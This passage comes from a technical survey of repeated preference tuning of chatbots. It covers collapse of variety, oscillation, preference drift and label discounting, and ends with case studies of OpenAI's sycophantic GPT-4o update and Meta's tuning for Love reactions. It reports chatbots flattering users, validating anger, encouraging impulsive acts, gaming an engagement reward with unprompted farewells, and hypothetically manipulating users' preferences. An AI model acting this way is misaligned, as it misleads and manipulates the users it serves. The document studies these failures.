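After one round, DPO's policy gives A exactly as often as people prefer it. Every later round counts the same preference again, until the 30% of people who like B almost never see it. This can happen even if nobody changes their mind and every label is accurate. With a fixed reference, A would stay at 73% or 70% however many rounds followed. But a fixed reference doesn't guarantee variety, since with β = 0.1, DPO would give A 99.98% of the time after a single round.

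Partial resets fall in between. In the IPO example, A's share settles at 88% if α = 0.5, but at 99.995% if α = 0.9. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for larger sets of responses when people's preferences follow a single ranking and don't weaken as responses get further apart in it. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet these conditions. With full resets, the policy eventually gives only the top response. With any smaller α, every response keeps some probability, but it can be tiny. This gradual collapse happens even if every update works as intended, unlike the sudden drop in quality in Google DeepMind's online runs.

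### Oscillation under cyclic preferences

When a group's preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Majorities of the three judges from the first section prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the policy gives A slightly more often, the samples contain more A, so C, which beats A, wins more often on average. The next policy gives more C, which raises B's win rate, and more B then raises A's. Developers might mistake this cycle for a real change in what people want.

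Chen and colleagues calculate when such a cycle keeps the policy away from an even split. If the winner of each comparison has a majority of ½ + a, and the original model and the fixed source of responses are both evenly split, oscillation persists under IPO when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

With full resets and any on-policy sampling, this is true for every β. For the three judges, a is 1/6. If the reference stays fixed and all the responses come from the current policy, IPO oscillates when β is below about 0.096. DPO's threshold is four times as high, about 0.38, so DPO would oscillate at the common setting of 0.1.

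They also give a condition that guarantees that IPO will settle on one policy from any starting point:

α + λN/(2β) < 1

N measures how far people's preferences are from even splits and is about 0.29 for the three judges. With β = 0.2 and only on-policy responses, α must be below 0.28. Developers can satisfy the condition by resetting the reference less completely, increasing β or using more responses from a fixed source. But a stable policy can still have almost no variety. In the 70% example, the condition holds with α = 0.9 if all responses come from a fixed source, yet the policy ends up choosing A 99.995% of the time.

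Chen and colleagues tested these rules on more realistic preferences, using human ratings of responses from the HelpSteer dataset. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or clarity, which can itself create cycles. This gave them 118 sets of cyclic preferences and 4,924 strongly consistent ones, each covering four responses. They then applied the update formula directly, without training any language models. Raising α or lowering β made the cyclic cases oscillate more on average and the consistent ones collapse more. Collapse looks like the more common risk, since only about 2% of the cases they kept were cyclic.

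### Loss of variety in tuned models

Language models' responses become less varied during post-training, but researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from four versions of OLMo-2-7B and measured how surprising later responses were, given the earlier ones. Variety fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that responses to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning.

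*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but DPO reduced it. After tuning, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of questions from a truthfulness test. In fiction, the loss of variety can appear as repeated names, such as "Elara" in stories by Google's Gemma models.

Some of this loss is useful, because good tuning removes bad answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2025 finding by Shypula and colleagues that preference-tuned models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs. It also cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, can't restore the variety that training removed.

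One explanation is that preference tuning strengthens majority tastes. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) reports that Slocum and colleagues found this effect in 2025 in preference learning with a KL penalty, much as in the A-and-B example.

The labels may also favour common responses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), research on a prompting method called *verbalised sampling* attributes much of the loss of variety to *typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the original model gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If judges add 0.1 times the logarithm of the original probability to each answer's reward, the optimum with β = 0.1 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the familiar answer rises to 69%. After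 four rounds with resets and the same bias, it reaches 88%.

These measurements compare successive stages of post-training, so they don't show how much variety a deployed model loses when developers repeat preference tuning. Most of the evidence about repetition comes from the small policies Wolf and colleagues trained, whose entropy fell, and from Chen and colleagues' calculations.

### Keeping variety over several rounds

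In theory, the surest protection is to keep the original reference model and use a β large enough to preserve some variety. A reference that slowly follows the policy gives weaker protection, because nothing permanently ties it to the original model. If the reference in the IPO example moves a tenth of the way towards the latest policy each round, on a logarithmic scale, A reaches 99% after 37 rounds instead of five. If the reference always mixes in the original model, A's share has a limit below 100%.

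Another option is to average the parameters of several past policies and use the result as the reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this over three rounds of DPO with Llama 3.2 3B. A reward model labelled each round's new responses, and the researchers reversed 10% of the labels to imitate human error. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the results with the SFT model's responses:

| Reference for the next round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
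|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average of past policies | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

The learned weights come from training on preference pairs, with a bonus for spreading weight across several policies. Without the bonus, nearly all the weight went to one policy, and the final win rate was 63.0%.

When no labels were reversed, ordinary iterative DPO improved each round, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%, so full resets did no visible harm over those three rounds. When half the labels were reversed, both iterative DPO and learned averaging ended close to 50%, because the labels contained no information. Fu and Xue didn't test a version that kept the original reference throughout, so averaging may be no better than that simpler option. They also measured only quality, so their results don't show how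 repeated rounds affect variety.

*Mixed sampling*, in which some of the compared responses come from a fixed source, helps with cycles. For the three judges, Chen and colleagues' formula suggests that DPO with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference can settle near an even split if no more than about 26% of the responses come from the current policy. But mixing doesn't stop collapse under consistent preferences if the reference keeps resetting. In the A-and-B example it makes no difference, because A's advantage is the same whatever the samples contain. With more than two responses, sampling the favourites more often can widen the gaps between them, so mixing may slow the collapse.

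Developers can also change the labels. The paper on direct diversity optimisation describes both DivPO, a method that encourages variety among the preferred responses, and versions of DPO that accept ties. If judges mark two answers as equally good, the tie provides no training signal to change their relative probabilities in any round. A forced choice between them gives one a small advantage, which resets then multiply.

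In verbalised sampling, which doesn't change the model, a user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking the model to list all the answers it could, and sometimes worse.

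## When prompts, judges or preferences change

In the experiments on repeated tuning, the simulated judge never changed, so old labels stayed correct and pooling them helped. In practice, developers collect labels over months or years, from different people and about different conversations. Whether an old label is still useful depends on what has changed since someone gave it.

### What can change between rounds

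Sometimes only the prompts change. Suppose a chatbot's users once asked mostly about presentations and now ask mostly about job interviews. The labels on the presenter's prompt are still right, but they cover less of what users ask.

The policy's responses change whenever developers tune it. If people preferred a warm answer to a cold one, that preference still holds after the policy stops giving cold answers, but the label is little help in deciding which of two warm answers is better.

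The judges or their guidelines may also change. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines after one version of its social chatbots used too many emojis. An annotator following new guidelines might reject a response that an earlier annotator rightly chose under the old ones.

Finally, the same people may come to prefer a different response, which is called preference drift. For example, users who liked a sympathetic opening sentence may tire of it after reading it a hundred times. The model can cause this drift, because people get used to its responses.

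New prompts and new responses change which comparisons matter, but not the correct label for any of them. Developers can therefore usually keep the old labels and add new ones. However, if the model is too limited to fit every comparison, a large number of old pairs can outweigh the ones that matter now.

New judges, guidelines or preferences can make old labels wrong. Suppose 73% of people used to prefer response B to response A, and 73% now prefer A. If developers pool 1,000 old labels with 250 new ones, 64% of the labels favour B, so a reward model trained on them still scores B higher. Adding more labels from the old period would make the model favour B more strongly.

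### How quickly a reward model ages

Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models in late 2024, each on all the labels collected up to a certain date. They then tested every model on each batch of labels, including batches from after its training. In the "static" comparisons, annotators read a finished conversation and judged the last reply. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each model predicted correctly:

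| Training labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the September model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over chance by the next batch. It did even worse on interactive comparisons, in which annotators chatted with a character themselves and judged each reply as it came. Its accuracy on these fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three.

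Retraining on the pooled labels restored accuracy. The December model predicted 73.5% to 75.4% of the static comparisons and 63.1% to 66.9% of the interactive ones, and it did at least as well on the September batch as the September model had. Nie and colleagues credit their nearly constant annotation guidelines, which kept labels from different months from contradicting each other.

The results show that a reward model can become nearly useless on new data within a month. They don't show that people's preferences changed, because the batches also contained different conversations and responses. If preferences had drifted steadily, the September model should have done worse in December than in October, but its accuracy was about the same. If many new labels had contradicted the old ones, the pooled model would probably have lost accuracy on some of the batches.

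These patterns don't rule out drift either. The comparisons differed from batch to batch, so a reward model could have learned different preferences for the older and newer kinds of conversation. To measure drift directly, developers would have to ask people to judge the same pairs again.

### Changed minds and inconsistent answers

People also answer the same question differently without having changed their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

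On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. If these departures are random, a person's two answers to the same question will differ 11% to 32% of the time. So if a developer relabels old pairs after a year and 30% of the answers have changed, there may have been no drift. Relabelling some pairs after a few days would show how much disagreement to expect from inconsistency alone.

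Keswani and colleagues also found signs that people's preferences really changed. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, and two models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. In three of four tests on the 153 least consistent people, models trained on one session also got worse at predicting later answers as more questions passed. These people may have been revising their views, or just answering more haphazardly.

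Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The study covered moral decisions over two weeks, so it provides little evidence about how fast people's taste in chatbot replies changes.

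Response times could provide some of the missing information, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers reward models that adapt to a new person without retraining, using a few examples in the input. It proves that these models can't adapt correctly to unfamiliar preferences from choices alone, even with unlimited data, but can if the examples also include response times.

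Inconsistent judgments also make it harder to measure how reward models age. In another test at Meta, three annotators judged every pair. When the test used one annotator's label per pair, chosen at random, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59% to at most 60%. On the pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Developers should therefore check whether a reward model has aged by testing it on pairs that several people judged the same way.

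### Giving old labels less weight

If preferences do drift, developers can make old labels count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by

γ^age

where age is the number of rounds since someone labelled the pair, and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the newest labels have a weight of 1, labels from ten rounds ago have a weight of 0.35, and labels from 20 rounds ago have a weight of 0.12. The weights of all past rounds add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10, so the training set never counts for more than ten rounds' worth of new labels.

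A smaller γ follows changes faster but uses less data, which makes the estimates noisier. Suppose developers collect 100 labels per round on whether people prefer A to B. About half do, and the share rises by 0.2 percentage points each round. The developers estimate the current share with a weighted average over a long history:

| γ | Random error (points) | Lag behind the current share (points) | Combined error (points) |
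|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Of these values, 0.8 is the best. If preferences drifted half as fast, 0.9 would be better, with a combined error of 1.5 points.

Son and colleagues split the error in the same way, into a learning term and a tracking term, and prove a bound on how much reward the resulting policy gives up. Their γ is

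γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where T is the number of rounds, B is a limit on how far the optimal policy's parameters move in total, and d is the number of those parameters. If drift per round becomes four times as large, 1 − γ doubles, for example from 0.1 to 0.2. Drift also makes labels less valuable. For a given B, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many in standard results for fixed preferences.

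The proof covers a simple kind of policy and assumes that developers know B, which they don't. In practice, they can instead set aside some of the newest labels, try several values of γ, and keep the one that best predicts those labels. The choice may not need to be precise, since any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy in a small simulation by Son and colleagues.

Other tests of the method used Llama 2 7B with simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, the labels moved gradually from American opinions on global issues to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other datasets, the labels switched from one reward model's choices to another's. Discounting's lead reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed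 on most pairs. When the models disagreed less, or when the preferences didn't change, discounting did about as well as DPO.

These tests measured how well the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs of responses, which is a poor guide to the quality of the responses it writes. Real drift may also be much slower than a complete change of judge. If guidelines change on a known date, developers can relabel or remove the affected pairs and keep the rest at full weight, instead of discounting pairs by age.

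### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

Discounting also reduces the weight of old labels that are still right. Suppose developers last collected labels on questions about grief 20 rounds ago. With γ = 0.9, those labels keep 12% of their weight, even if nobody's preferences about such answers have changed. Later training on other topics could then undo what the policy learned from those labels, because the policy uses the same parameters for every topic. Researchers call a sharp loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

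In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues group the remedies by how they protect old behaviour. *Replay* mixes some old examples into the new training data. This is a direct approach, but developers must store the old examples, which privacy rules may not allow. *Regularisation* penalises changes to parameters that earlier tasks depend on. Other methods give each task its own small set of parameters, which protects old tasks well but can stop the model from applying what it learned in one task to another.

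Replay is a problem for DPO because each time developers replay a pair with unanimous labels, its margin grows further. *COPR* (2024) avoids this by giving each set of labelled responses a finite target. It computes the target from the formula for RLHF's optimum, with the policy from before the current task as the reference model, but rescales the probabilities over the labelled responses only. The reward r in the formula comes from each response's rank. With two responses, the better one gets 0.5 and the worse one −0.5.

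Suppose people compared A and C for the presenter and preferred C. The starting policy gives A 50% of the time and C 20%, so C has 29% of their combined probability. With β = 1, the target for C's share is 52%. When a new task arrives, COPR trains the policy on the new targets and measures how far the policy is from the old targets on a stored sample of prompts. If that distance exceeds its value at the start of the new task, COPR increases the weight on the old targets.

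*COPR* reports better results than other continual-learning methods according to reward scores, GPT-4 and human judges. The test trained models on three tasks in sequence: helpful and harmless dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and film reviews. The results show that the method can retain old skills when the prompts change, but not what happens when people reverse a preference. In that case, the old targets would hold the policy to answers that people no longer want. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that when preferences change, developers need to reweight conflicting old preferences instead of treating them all as equally reusable.

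New labels can also fail to change a model when they should. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on contested topics during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on one dataset raised a model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. DPO on a standard preference dataset then changed the shares of supportive, neutral and opposed answers on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 13 points, and PPO changed them by up to 20.

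Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to the pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually expressed much the same values. When they built pairs with a clear contrast in values, preference tuning did change the models' positions. Developers who want a model to follow a new preference therefore need pairs that differ in the relevant respect. For example, if users have tired of sympathetic openings, new labels won't teach the model this when both responses in each pair have equally sympathetic openings.

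### When a model changes its users' preferences

The preference changes discussed so far had causes outside the model. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are later trained and tested on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route after a concert. If enough drivers follow the recommendation, the route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

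A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own deployment produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would perform better when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. Repeated retraining can reach a stable model, but that model may not be optimal.

Suppose people who have never used a chatbot prefer 100-word replies, and every 100 words in the chatbot's replies adds 50 words to the length users prefer. Developers start with 100-word replies, and users come to prefer 150 words. The developers retrain the model to write 150 words, and users then prefer 175. With further rounds of retraining, the length approaches a stable point of 200 words, where replies are as long as users want.

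But longer replies also take more time to read. Let the cost to users, with lengths in hundreds of words, be

(reply length − preferred length)² + preferred length

where the last term stands for the reading time that users come to accept. With 100-word replies, users prefer 150 words and the cost is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. With 200-word replies, the cost is 0 + 2 = 2. The developers' starting point was the optimum, and every round of retraining made things worse. Each round treated users' current taste as fixed, so it never counted the cost of changing that taste.

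Retraining may not reach a stable point if the model's influence is too strong. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data that respond partly to the model and partly to outside events. They show that repeated retraining can follow a changing stable point if the model's influence is weak enough and outside conditions change slowly, but not if those conditions change unpredictably. Data that the model doesn't affect make retraining more stable. In the chatbot example, if every extra 100 words in the replies raised the preferred length by 150 words, the replies would grow without limit. If half the labels came from people who had never used the chatbot, the average preferred length would rise by only 75 words, and the process would settle.

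Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. In one example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions, which raises their watch time. Hardt proves that if watch time also depends at least slightly on quality, retraining with a large enough penalty on big predictions eventually makes predictions proportional to quality. The platform then ranks the videos correctly, even though its promotion has inflated their watch time.

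Hardt's formula assumes that promotion affects all videos equally. If promotion affects some more than others, the formula can rank a worse video first. Preference tuning may well have this problem, since exposure could change people's taste for warmth or length more than their taste for accuracy. The theorems also concern predictions rather than policies tuned with RLHF or DPO.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a process closer to preference tuning. In each round, users pick their favourite of several model outputs, and developers train the next model on those picks. Users' preferences then move towards what the new model typically produces. The paper cites evidence of this shift, including a finding that biased AI writing assistants changed users' opinions on the topic they were writing about.

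Suppose a model writes in two styles, formal 60% of the time and chatty 40%, and users initially like both equally. They choose between two samples at a time, and in each round their taste moves halfway towards the model's average output. With one setting for how sharply users choose, the formula gives these results:

| Rounds | Formal responses | Users who prefer formal to chatty |
|---|---|---|
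| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 79% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 87% |

If the model had started with 60% chatty responses, the chatty style would have won in the same way. The collapse in the previous section amplified an existing majority, but here the process creates the majority. Developers who looked only at the latest labels would see that most users prefer what the model does and conclude that tuning had worked.

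Wei and colleagues prove that a style with a large enough initial advantage takes over when all the training data come from users' picks. They also prove that mixing in enough data from a fixed source leads to a single outcome, whatever the starting point. In the example, if half of each round's training data come from a source with equal amounts of both styles, the model returns to 50% of each. The fixed data pull the outcome towards whatever balance the developers chose for them, so the result doesn't show which style is better. The experiments used only GPT-2 and small image models, with simulated users, so the size of the effect in deployed chatbots is unknown.

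### Which preferences should count

When preferences change, developers have to decide which ones the model should satisfy. Discounting old labels favours people's later preferences, while protecting old targets, as COPR does, favours their earlier ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible answers and find a serious weakness in each.

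One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates it −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later theory +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three, so it learns to convert him. Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when developers collected his ratings, the system would keep him one. Retraining might not help, because Bob would give the same ratings again.

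Even serving someone's original goals can lead to a bad result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he became.

Six of the answers differ mainly in whose judgment they use:

| Preferences that count | Reason for using them | Main weakness |
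|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the start | The system gains nothing directly by changing them | It can lock in early views or pursue a goal that someone has abandoned |
| Those people have at each moment | The person living through each moment judges it | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Those people have at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It ignores what they objected to before the system influenced them |
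| Those people would have had without the system | Preferences can still change naturally | The system can't help people improve on that natural change |
| One set that the developers consider correct | It works if they choose well | Someone has to make that choice |
| All of them, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | No version of the person has reason to object | The system may have to do nothing |

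The other two answers limit the system's influence, either by forbidding it to affect preferences or by making it consider only its next action. The second limit still allows manipulation such as clickbait, which works in a single step. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait, because users who feel cheated click less later.

Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to using people's preferences at the end, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score well by persuading or flattering them. But they judge it before seeing any later consequences. The presenter in the first section, for example, might prefer to hear that there is no need to prepare, and regret that choice after the talk. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments collected during a conversation can mislead developers when the consequences come later, and proposes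 tracking how people's evaluations change over time.

Asking people again later would reveal the presenter's regret, but not what happened to Bob, who would say he was glad to have seen the conspiracy theories. To detect that kind of influence, developers would need to compare users with similar people who hadn't used the system. Even then, a difference between the groups would show only that the system had changed its users' preferences. A good tutor would also change what its users want, and most people would call that a success.

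## What happened when deployed chatbots were tuned on user feedback

In most of the experiments so far, the judges were paid annotators or larger models. A deployed chatbot also gets feedback from its users, who press thumbs-up, add emoji reactions, ask for a different answer or stop replying. OpenAI, Meta and the code editor company Cursor have each described what happened when they tuned models on these *user signals*.

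### Arguments for and against user signals

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so their choices may not reflect what users care about. User feedback comes from the people the chatbot is meant to serve and concerns prompts they actually sent. It also keeps arriving, which matters because a reward model can lose much of its accuracy on new conversations within a month.

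However, most users never react. On the Meta AI chatbot, users gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to only about 0.1% of messages, and the people who react may not be typical. A reaction also concerns a single response, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a different one, and developers can't treat it as a preference pair. They usually train a classifier to predict how likely a response is to get the reaction, then use that probability as a reward.

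Nie and colleagues, who tuned Meta's social chatbots, found several biases in these classifiers:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they often give one to the answer that follows. The classifier therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The classifier therefore favours flattery.
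- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests. The classifier can predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the type of conversation.
- The classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, which the latest response didn't cause.

Like annotators, users also react before they know how things turn out, and they are unlikely to come back later to change a reaction.

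### How approval rewards agreement

A model is *sycophantic* if it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how preference tuning can make this worse. If people tend to choose answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and tuning then makes the policy agree with false premises too. Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose 55% of people prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equally good answers, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

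Researchers studied sycophancy well before the incidents below. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined whether five assistants matched users' views, deferred to their factual claims or copied their mistakes. The study is one source of the common view that models become sycophantic because they learn to earn human approval. But Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this.

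Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the two sides were measuring different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretrained models to fully tuned ones. In one test, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every pretrained model already gave weight to such claims, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. In another, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

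Giving in to objections therefore seems to come from post-training. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that preference tuning alone is responsible. However, Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found most of the increase occurred during preference tuning.

Users may not notice sycophancy, in which case collecting more of their feedback won't fix it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

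### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The April update was the latest of several to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. Its changes in April included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them supplemented the existing reward signals with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

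OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was true in general.

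A small calculation shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do this. Suppose the reference model gives an honest reply and a flattering reply equally often, and the main reward is 1 higher for the honest one. Three changes each add 0.4 to the flattering reply's reward. With β = 0.2, the optimum is:

| Changes included | Honest reply's advantage in reward | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
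| None | 1.0 | 99% |
| One | 0.6 | 95% |
| Two | 0.2 | 73% |
| All three | −0.2 | 27% |

In a hypothetical case, a developer who tested each change separately would see honest replies fall only from 99% to 95%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. OpenAI also didn't report retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would have tested its explanation directly.

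Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an *A/B test*, in which the company gave a small group of users the new model and compared their reactions and usage with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company later called wrong.

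For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the episode and related problems. The newspaper reports that the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI says testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, but the newspaper reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The newspaper is also firmer than OpenAI about the cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

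OpenAI spent two days watching early usage, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The thumbs reward added in April therefore can't be the only cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, unless earlier updates also used such data. They may have, because OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a regular part of shaping its models in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

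OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a release, even if the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

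### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta tuned a chatbot to attract Love reactions from users and measured the side effects. They chose Love reactions partly because these predicted whether people kept using Meta AI. New users whose share of loved responses on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up responses went with 5% higher odds.

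The researchers trained a classifier on a million conversations, about 100,000 of which had received a Love reaction (a heart), to predict the probability of that reaction. They tested it by scoring responses to 10,000 fixed prompts from ten past versions of the chatbot. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. But Meta hadn't tuned any of those versions to attract Love reactions, so the result doesn't show that the classifier's predictions would stay accurate for a model trained to maximise them.

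The researchers then tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried three weights for Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
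| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A million prompts produced only about 1,000 hearts in the baseline group, so the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is much clearer, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

Safety scores fell for both tuned models. The paper's introduction mentions a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the model with that gain was clearly less helpful, according to the reward model used to measure helpfulness. Han and colleagues consider the model with the smaller Love weight better balanced.

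The farewells came from the data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart because people often react as a conversation ends. The classifier learned this pattern, and tuning made the model say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, the most strongly tuned model answered each line of gibberish with another farewell. Both tuned models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

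The farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" are still twice as likely as others to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% increases the total by about 2%. The change in tone probably mattered more. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the Love reward did little to discourage cheerful but false answers.

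In a weighted sum of rewards, a high Love score can make up for a low helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest optimising the Love score only when helpfulness is high. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not when they have just asked a question.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a much longer programme at Meta, in which Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. The explicit goal was engagement, although the main reward came from paid annotators' choices of the more engaging response. Meta also predicted thumbs-up reactions and whether users would continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help select examples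 for supervised fine-tuning. It kept them out of reinforcement learning because of the biases described above and the failure of version 12.

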